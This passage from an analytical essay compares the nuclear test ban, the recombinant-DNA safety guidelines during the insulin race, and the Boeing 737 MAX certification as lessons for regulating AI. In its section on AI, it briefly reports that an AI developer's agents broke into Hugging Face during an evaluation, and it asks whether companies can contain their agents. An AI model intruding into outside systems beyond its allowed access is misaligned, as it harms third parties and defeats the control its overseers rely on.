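| 1954, starting with Castle Bravo, to 1958 | 205 | 140 | 74 |
| 1959 to August 1961, during the moratorium | 4 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| September 1961 to December 1962 | 176 | 257 | 90 |
| 1963, the year of the treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 to 1980 | 63 | 31 | 18 |

So 441 of the explosions came before the treaty and 63 came after it.

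### Castle Bravo

The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Tina Cordova, who co-founded an organisation for people who lived downwind, told the UN General Assembly in August 2026 that nobody had warned her family before or after it. She said every generation of her family since then has suffered from cancer, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), though one family's history can't show which cancers the test caused.

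The danger became much harder to overlook on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, produced unexpectedly heavy fallout. Within hours the fallout reached 82 people on two atolls about 200 kilometres away and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. It also reached 28 American servicemen and 159 people on atolls further east.

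The people on Rongelap, one of the two nearer atolls, received an average external dose of 1.9 sieverts before they were evacuated a few days later. (The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that allows for the effect on the body.) That is more than 500 times the 0.0035 sieverts that UNSCEAR estimates the average person will receive over all time from all the atmospheric tests together.

If Bravo counts as the first credible public warning, the first serious harm came no later than the warning and may have come years earlier. Some estimates put doses from the first Soviet test, in August 1949, at about 2 sieverts in one district of Siberia, although the committee treats these figures with caution. On a strict reading of the five dates, this would be a case of ignorance, because people were hurt before the public knew enough to demand a rule.

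That reading would leave out most of what happened, because fallout accumulates and more than four fifths of the fission yield came after Bravo but before the treaty. When harm builds up over time, the amount of damage that follows the warning matters more than the date of the first injury.

### How much damage fallout did

The best-known official estimate covers only the Nevada tests and only one substance, iodine-131, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk, and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute found that iodine-131 from Nevada could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers (reported in Los Angeles Times, 2003), with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much fallout landed in each place, how much of it each person took in, or how much a given dose raises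 the risk.

Scaling this estimate up to all testing would be a mistake. A technical appendix from the CDC, the American public health agency, puts the fission yield of the Nevada tests at about 1 megaton, compared with about 150 for the large tests elsewhere. But the Nevada tests left almost all their debris in the lower atmosphere, and most of it fell on the United States while the iodine was still radioactive. Most of the debris from the large tests rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for about a year, by which time most of the short-lived substances had decayed.

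UNSCEAR gives worldwide radiation doses from fallout but no worldwide death toll. The average annual dose peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963. Estimating deaths from that figure would require assuming a risk from very small doses and multiplying it by billions of people, so the result would depend mostly on the assumption. The harm is death or injury to individuals, but it is spread so thinly that in most cases nobody can say whose cancer the tests caused.

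### Why agreement took so long

A government that stopped testing while its rival continued could expect to fall behind in weapons design. The United States exploded a 10-megaton thermonuclear device in 1952, the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in 1953, and the American Bravo test followed six months later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the start of official talks on a test ban to 1955. The Soviet Union at first wanted to combine a ban with wider disarmament, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomatic history.

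President Dwight Eisenhower resisted a test ban during his first term and supported it in his second. A reference article from EBSCO credits the change to a nuclear scientist who persuaded his administration that it could detect violations. In 1958 the United States proposed a ban with frequent on-site inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the two sides then deadlocked because the United States insisted on inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to agree on a treaty first and on verification later. Each position made some sense for a government that distrusted the other, since a ban without inspection might restrain only the side that obeyed it, and foreign inspectors might be spies.

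Meanwhile, the two countries suspended testing without a treaty. The approaching moratorium seems to have caused a rush to test before it began. The Soviet Union set off 19 explosions at one Arctic site in the 26 days to 25 October 1958, and the world total for that year was 91, twice the 1957 total. The moratorium then worked well for almost three years. Only France tested in the atmosphere during that time, exploding its first four bombs in Algeria. It had made no promise to stop.

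The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, then resumed under President John F. Kennedy in 1961 and stalled again over inspections. Eisenhower and Kennedy both faced pressure in the United States to end the moratorium. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) compares this pressure with a later debate about new American warheads. But the Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September 1961, and set off 58 atmospheric explosions in nine weeks, including one of 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed two weeks later, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from Atomic Archive, and began a long series in the Pacific the following April.

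Almost half the fission yield of all atmospheric testing came in the 16 months after the moratorium broke down. The moratorium had probably just delayed some of these tests. A programme of 58 explosions also takes preparation, so the Soviet Union was very likely getting ready while the moratorium still held. Hidden progress also makes cheating more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there the threat of retaliation restrains the firms. That threat failed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing even though it must have expected an American response.

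### What made the treaty possible

In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban that covered only the atmosphere. This avoided the hardest part of the dispute over inspections. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris far beyond the testing country, and other countries can collect and analyse that debris. Scientists later used debris in the stratosphere to estimate the fission yields of Chinese tests without China's help. An underground explosion usually releases little debris, so foreign governments must rely largely on seismic measurements. Testers could make those measurements less reliable by setting off several charges at once.

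Nearly two years passed before the three governments agreed on a ban of this kind. Once they left out underground tests, they no longer needed inspectors on Soviet soil, and the final negotiations in Moscow took only 12 days, ending on 25 July 1963, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Public concern about fallout surely contributed to the treaty, and Atomic Archive's history gives it most of the credit. The treaty's stated aim, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), was "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". But neither public concern nor the ability to detect tests explains why agreement came in 1963 and not in 1961, because concern had been growing for years and governments could already detect atmospheric tests when Kennedy and Macmillan made their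 proposal.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 better explains the timing. It brought the two governments close to nuclear war and gave them a reason to show they could agree on something. They had also just finished the largest test programmes in history, so giving up atmospheric tests was probably less of a sacrifice than it would have been in 1961. If the crisis was essential, the precedent is not very comforting, because the remedy was available before most of the tests of 1961 and 1962 but the governments adopted it only after a near-catastrophe of a different kind.

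### What the treaty did and did not do

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it came into force on 10 October. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground explosions that did not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible.

The world average dose from fallout fell by about 95%, from its peak in 1963 to less than 0.006 millisieverts a year in the 1990s. The treaty did not start this decline, because all three governments had stopped atmospheric testing by the end of 1962, but it made the pause last. Nobody could fine a superpower for breaking the rule, so the case has no clear date of first enforcement. The deterrent was that the other governments would notice a violation and could start testing again themselves.

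The arms race continued through underground testing. UNSCEAR counts 1,876 underground tests by all countries, more than three times the number in the atmosphere, and 32 of the underground tests in Nevada leaked radioactive material beyond the site. The treaty was too weak to limit the development of nuclear weapons, but it was effective, though late, in protecting people from fallout. Governments could accept it largely because they could still test underground, so a treaty that tried to stop weapons development would probably not have been possible.

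France and China stayed outside the treaty and carried out all 63 of the later atmospheric explosions, the last of them a Chinese test in 1980. From 1968 to 1988, Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive substance, in the northern hemisphere. But France and China produced only about a tenth of the fission yield of all atmospheric tests, and their refusal to join did not lead the other three nuclear powers to resume testing in the atmosphere. Even without these two determined competitors, the treaty removed most of the danger it was meant to address.

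### The ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban underground tests too. The conference that negotiated it could act only by consensus and failed to reach one, so the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. So far, 188 countries have signed the treaty, and Tonga became the 179th to ratify it in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026).

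The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Even so, testing has nearly stopped. Robert Floyd, who runs the treaty's organisation, counts fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before. This restraint has lasted about ten times as long as the 1958 moratorium, but it too depends on each government believing that the others are complying. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he intended to resume American testing to keep level with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both deny it, and Russia has said it will test if the United States does. Floyd warned in a Kommersant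 interview, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, that a test by one major power could set off a "domino effect".

Checking compliance still takes a lot of work. In November 2026, about 250 experts took 150 tonnes or so of equipment to Namibia to practise investigating a fictional test (Africanews, *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires*, 2026). In September, the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the alleged Chinese tests. A decoupled explosion takes place in a cavity that muffles the shock.

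### How far the comparison extends to AI

Four differences make AI harder to regulate than atmospheric testing.

- **Visibility.** A training run, the long computation that produces a model, spreads no debris. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they can't easily tell whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. In this respect training is closer to an underground test than to one in the open air.
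- **A clear line.** An atmospheric explosion either happened or it didn't. A rule for frontier models has to define which models are dangerous and how much testing is enough, and developers can dispute both.
- **Outsiders.** Before the treaty, its three original parties were responsible for all but four of the 441 atmospheric explosions. A few companies lead in AI too, but others can enter. How much this matters depends on the harm. A rule that covers most developers might prevent most everyday injuries, just as the treaty prevented most fallout, but a single outsider could still cause an irreversible disaster.
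- **Money.** A nuclear test earned nothing, whereas a more capable model can bring in revenue, so a developer that holds back gives up more than its place in the race.

The underground exemption also has no obvious counterpart in AI. A government might restrict only what companies release and let them develop whatever they like internally, so that the race continued but its dangers stayed away from the public. That could work for harms that arise through customers, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation. Some underground tests also leaked, but most contained their debris, and it is not clear that AI companies can yet contain their agents as reliably.

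AI is easier to regulate than nuclear testing was because its developers are companies. Kennedy could not send inspectors to a Soviet test site without Soviet consent, which held up a treaty for years. A government can pass a law without a company's agreement and order any company on its territory to open its records, admit inspectors and pay a fine. A domestic rule on AI can therefore work without a way to detect training runs from a distance.

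The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. If they tried to limit what their companies build, each would have to verify what happens in the other's laboratories, which it has no power to enter. The negotiators of 1963 avoided this problem by banning only tests they could detect from outside. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders can detect the dangerous part of AI development.

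## The race to clone human insulin under safety rules, 1974 to 1982

Genetic engineers put off some of their own experiments in 1974, before they knew of any harm, whereas governments had banned atmospheric nuclear tests only after fallout spread around the world. The US government issued safety rules for genetic engineering in 1976, and three groups then raced to make human insulin in bacteria while those rules were in force. One group broke the rules, another took its work to a British germ-warfare establishment, and the winner chose a method that faced lighter restrictions.

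The technique they used, recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different species. A scientist cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of DNA from a bacterium), inserts a gene from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies, or clones, the foreign gene every time it divides, and may also make the protein the gene codes for. Insulin was an attractive target because diabetics relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Johnson, who directed research at Eli Lilly, a large insulin maker, recalled in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that the American supply of those glands fell sharply between 1970 and 1975 while demand kept growing.

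### The moratorium and Asilomar

The first warning came in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared this could make the bacteria more dangerous to people. Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment.

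Others soon made gene splicing much easier, notably Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In September 1973 *Science* published a letter from the chairs of a scientific conference, asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on its possible hazards. The academy formed one under Berg, and in July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments it thought most dangerous. These were experiments with animal tumour viruses and any that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the nearest precedent was in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that could help Germany.

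Scientists kept to the moratorium. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan knew of no violations, and Johnson says that Lilly stopped work too. But the pause covered only some experiments and lasted only seven months. It also left scientists free to prepare to profit from the research. Cohen and Boyer both signed Berg's letter, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before the conference that was to decide what would follow the moratorium. Cobb (2025) says in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that publicity about the patent would have made the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves look like a way of getting rich.

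About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Alexander Capron, who was there, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about the work they were going to do. Cobb thinks they accepted restrictions because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones.

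### What the rules required

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, adopted the conference's conclusions as interim rules within a day of its end and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's official 1983 account, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of laboratory. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 kept air flowing inwards so that microbes would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required scientists to use bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory and only plasmids that NIH had certified.

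Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not want to leave the matter to NIH. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a board of residents to study the danger. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977.

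### San Francisco breaks the rules

The UCSF group, led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, first wanted to clone the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 an NIH committee approved a better plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard by telephone that NIH had approved the plasmid, and he started work.

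On 4 February Ullrich and his colleagues learned that approval was not enough. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining their existing ones until at least 3 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after Rutter had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he had wanted "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". NIH certified a different plasmid in April, and Ullrich cloned the gene again. On 23 May the university announced its success without mentioning the first attempt.

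The public found out on 30 September 1977, when Nicholas Wade reported the breach in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how UCSF had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action. But in 1995, a federal judge in a patent case between the university and Lilly found that the researchers had knowingly violated the guidelines after 4 February. The university appealed.

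Eventually obeying the rule delayed UCSF by about two months, and the breach was still causing it legal trouble two decades later. Rivalry surely contributed to the breach. Cook-Deegan contrasts a race that scientists ran hour by hour with a committee that met four times a year, and an observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". But the episode is weak evidence that racing made the work more dangerous. The designers of pBR322 expected it to be less likely than other plasmids to spread between bacteria, and tests in May 1977 supported that expectation. The plasmid that Ullrich had to use instead was less safe, so the delay in certification worked against the purpose of the guidelines here.

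### Harvard goes to England and Genentech changes its method

Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, so Walter Gilbert's Harvard group took its materials to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes changing all his clothes, showering on the way in and out, and having a gas mask within reach.

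Gilbert's team took RNA, the working copy of a gene, from a human tumour that made insulin. They converted it into DNA and tried to pick out the insulin gene using the rat version as a tag, but after a month they had failed. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, reported that a contaminated tube had ruined the experiments. Contamination can happen in any laboratory, but Gilbert could have tried again much more easily at home. Harvard's special containment laboratory did not begin work until 31 October 1978, according to Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*.

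By then the race was over. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech in April 1976. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 the company hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the gene from scratch. The guidelines were strict about natural animal DNA because it might carry unknown fragments, including dormant tumour viruses. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence the chemists choose. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, later said the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

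The plan was a gamble because nobody yet knew whether genes that people had designed and synthesised would work in bacteria (Riggs, 2020, *Making, Cloning, and the Expression of Human Insulin Genes in Bacteria*). Genentech first tried a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced in December 1977 that it had succeeded. It then put synthetic genes for the two chains of the insulin molecule into *E. coli* and joined the chains afterwards. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* dates this success to August 1978, the month of Gilbert's failure in England. Lilly took the product through clinical trials, and regulators in four countries, including the United States, approved it in 1982.

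Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won. We can't know, since Genentech's method might have been the fastest anyway. But the case shows a possibility that most race models leave out because they assume precautions slow a developer down. The guidelines gave Genentech a reason to look for a method that needed fewer precautions, and the one it found was also fast enough to win.

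### Why scientists obeyed, and who didn't have to

Federal research money was conditional on following the guidelines, so a university scientist who ignored them could lose the grants that paid for the laboratory. The profession was also small enough that everyone would hear about it. After Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in July 1980, he resigned as head of his department and NIH ended several of his grants. Cook-Deegan, however, considers his breach of the rules on human experiments much more serious than his breach of the DNA guidelines. In another case, NIH suspended Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA funding at Harvard for five months after an inquiry found a document missing from its files, but later cleared him.

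| Date | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1971 among specialists; September 1973 in public |
| Rule adopted | February 1975 (interim); June 1976 (full guidelines) |
| Rule in application | From adoption, for federally funded work |
| First penalty for an actual breach | 1981, against Cline |
| First serious harm | None known |

Most scientists complied with the rules from the start, so the regulatory lag was much shorter than the nearly eight years between the public warning and that penalty.

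Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and a federal committee recommended extending the rules to industry, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Cook-Deegan says this was because scientists had come to think that accidents were unlikely to be dangerous, the first cloned genes made the benefits obvious, the NIH committee had begun to work, and biologists lobbied hard against legislation. He doesn't mention fear of a foreign rival, so the case offers little support for premise 4, that rivalry itself weakens the law. He thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if it had known about UCSF's breach in the spring of 1977.

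Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway. NIH set up a voluntary scheme for them in January 1980, and federal inspectors visited Lilly's laboratories. The companies also had self-interested reasons to cooperate: Congress could have taken up the subject again, several cities and two states had made the guidelines compulsory, and companies needed drug regulators' approval to sell insulin. Much of Genentech's early work also took place in Boyer's university laboratory, where the guidelines presumably applied.

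### How the rules were relaxed

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was harmless and adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, three months after Genentech announced its insulin. The agency lowered the containment level for most experiments, exempted some and put more outsiders on its committees. From then on it changed the guidelines about every three months, usually to relax them.

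Talbot, an NIH official, attributes the changes to evidence about risk. Yi says political pressure for deregulation and private ownership also contributed. Industry did want looser rules. Johnson complains that Asilomar had too few experts on infectious disease or industrial fermentation. Johnson also says it led to a limit of 10 litres per culture because laboratory centrifuges couldn't conveniently handle more. The limit ruled out commercial production, although nobody had suggested that a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous.

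The scientists at Asilomar had to judge the risks of recombinant DNA before they had good evidence, and they overestimated them. This is another example of the early half of the Collingridge dilemma. Their mistake did less damage than the Delaney Clause because NIH could change a guideline in months, whereas Congress took 38 years to change that statute. Cook-Deegan thinks an inflexible law on recombinant DNA would have been a serious error.

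By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard, so there was probably no disaster for the guidelines to prevent. The case shows that competitors can accept safety rules during a race. But these rules delayed them by months rather than years, and became looser as the competitors neared their goal. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken heavier or permanent restrictions more often.

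### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want restraint in AI often cite Asilomar. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls it a helpful comparison. In 2017, AI researchers met there to agree on their own principles, which Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, judges weak and speculative.

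In remarks reported by Quartz, Berg wrote that most genetic engineers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. The difference matters because the threat of losing a grant means little to a company that raises its money from investors and customers. No equivalent of NIH backs AI developers' voluntary pauses.

Cobb took part in a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and came away pessimistic about AI. He argues that people must debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that large financial interests have already made it too late to do much about AI until the damage becomes overwhelming. The insulin race is a partial counterexample, because the companies largely complied with the NIH guidelines even though Stanford had applied for its patent and Boyer had founded Genentech before NIH issued them. However,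 the commercial interests were tiny compared with those behind AI today.

Other critics object to who made the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually breeds distrust. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, say that policing by experts is never enough and that AI needs democratic oversight. Michael John Gorman, in an op-ed quoted by the MIT STS Program after a symposium in June 2026, prefers the Cambridge debate as a model for governing AI because ordinary citizens helped shape the rules.

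However, a wider group may find it harder to agree. The 2025 meeting brought together about 300 people, many from groups absent in 1975. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) notes that they came from 25 countries and many disciplines. They produced 27 appeals instead of one set of rules, and Cobb attributes this difference to a much broader agenda. In Cambridge, by contrast, seven residents with a narrow question and a deadline took about six months to reach a decision close to what the experts had proposed.

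## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator in place and a race with Airbus

The American rules on genetic engineering were new and private companies could ignore them, but Boeing could not sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it as safe. The FAA had been certifying versions of the Boeing 737 since 1967, and it certified the newest, the 737 MAX, in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

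The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of its findings rest on Boeing's own emails and test records rather than on the staff's opinions.

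### Why Boeing built the MAX

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees in January 2011 that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

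That spring, American Airlines told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family. It also committed to buying 100 re-engined 737s, because Boeing had changed its mind about offering them. Boeing formally announced the MAX in August, with commitments for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst put the cost of re-engining the 737 at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

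Competition with Airbus therefore determined which aircraft Boeing built. The MAX became dangerous because of Boeing's efforts to make it cheap for airlines to adopt. Updating the 737 was not dangerous in itself, since Boeing had done it safely before.

### The goal of avoiding simulators

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive training. Boeing therefore made it a design objective that the FAA would require no more than 16 hours of computer-based lessons and no simulator time. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so that requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million on the firm orders and nearly twice that if Southwest used every option.

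This goal affected the aircraft's design. In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed so that pilots can check the measured speed against it. Managers refused because of the cost and because the indicator might have led to simulator training.

In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX, although the FAA was still questioning this. In August 2016 the agency provisionally agreed that computer lessons would be enough, and estimated that they would take about two hours. Some foreign airlines later asked about simulator training. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one of them out of it, and told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

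### How MCAS got through certification

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

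Boeing had several chances to see the danger:

- **November 2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents but told the committee that it had no record of giving them to the FAA, and that the rules did not require it to.
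- **June 2013.** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim. Their minutes warned that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".
- **March 2016.** Two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
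- **June 2016.** After a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot who fought the system could gradually lose the aircraft's balance. In both crashes, the pilots were fighting repeated activations.

The minutes of June 2013 are the best evidence in this case for premise 1, that rivalry lowers safety effort, because employees gave cost and training as reasons for playing down the software. But some of the failure came from ignorance. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed 10 seconds to respond.

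### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's engineers to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of a design comply with its rules. This helps because the people who understand a new system best usually work for the company developing it, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do this work itself. But the authorised engineers still work for the manufacturer, and the FAA may not learn of a problem unless they report it.

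On the MAX, the representatives often did not report problems to the FAA. One agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and at least four knew about the test pilot's slow response. Another raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not take them to the FAA after colleagues discounted them. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, and a representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The House Transportation Committee accepted that staying silent broke no rule in some of these cases.

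When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

This arrangement had also drawn a public warning just over two years before the FAA certified the MAX. Regulators had grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, in January 2013 after two battery fires. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate and that both the FAA and Boeing's representatives had missed critical defects.

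The FAA did not get a complete picture of MCAS until it began a review in January 2019, after the first crash and 22 months after certification. The draft review found no breach of FAA regulations, although it questioned some assumptions about how pilots would react. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the regulations must be inadequate, yet its fact sheet for its reform bill (House Transportation Committee, 2020) said that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. Either the rules were too weak or the FAA failed to notice that Boeing had broken one.

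In both cases, the basic problem was that the FAA depended on Boeing for knowledge and staff. The agency had the legal power to demand a second sensor or simulator training, but it couldn't use that power well without knowing what MCAS did. An outside auditor of an AI developer would have the same kind of problem if it had to rely on the developer's own tests.

### The risk estimate after the first crash

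Indonesia's accident report, which the House committee summarises, describes a near miss the day before the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a faulty refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX, and on the aircraft's next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the tail control. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018 a new crew took off in the same aircraft, struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

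The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway tail control. The agency had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. It then estimated that if nobody fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). That is roughly one every three years. Gizmodo gives the projected death toll as 2,920.9, or about 190 per accident. The estimate included five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board.

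The decision to keep the MAX flying is easier to defend than these figures make it look, because the FAA planned to have the software fixed by July 2019, not to leave it unchanged for 45 years. Spread evenly over the future fleet, 15.4 accidents would mean one for every 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet in service had fewer than 400 aircraft when the second crash occurred, and would have accumulated only about 200 such years before July. On this rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the fix was between 1% and 2%. The FAA's method may weigh near-term risk differently, but officials could have seen the danger as small without ignoring their own estimate.

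The estimate's main weakness was its assumption, pointed out by House committee chair Peter DeFazio, that 99 out of 100 flight crews would cope with the failure. Of the two crews known by then to have faced it, one had crashed and the other had survived with help from a third pilot. The directive should have improved the odds, but these two cases did not support a success rate of 99%.

The FAA has defended its decision in several ways. A representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* said that the agency had known from the start that an unsafe condition existed, but that such analyses often overstate the danger. The FAA relied on an agreement with Boeing to tell crews what to do. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told committee staff that pilots "are part of the system". The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified that officials had not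 known the crash's root cause, but later said in written answers that they had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

DeFazio said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a high estimate, and that analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) examined the method behind the estimate. Its expert panel made 13 recommendations for improving the method, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

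### From the first crash to the grounding and the new law

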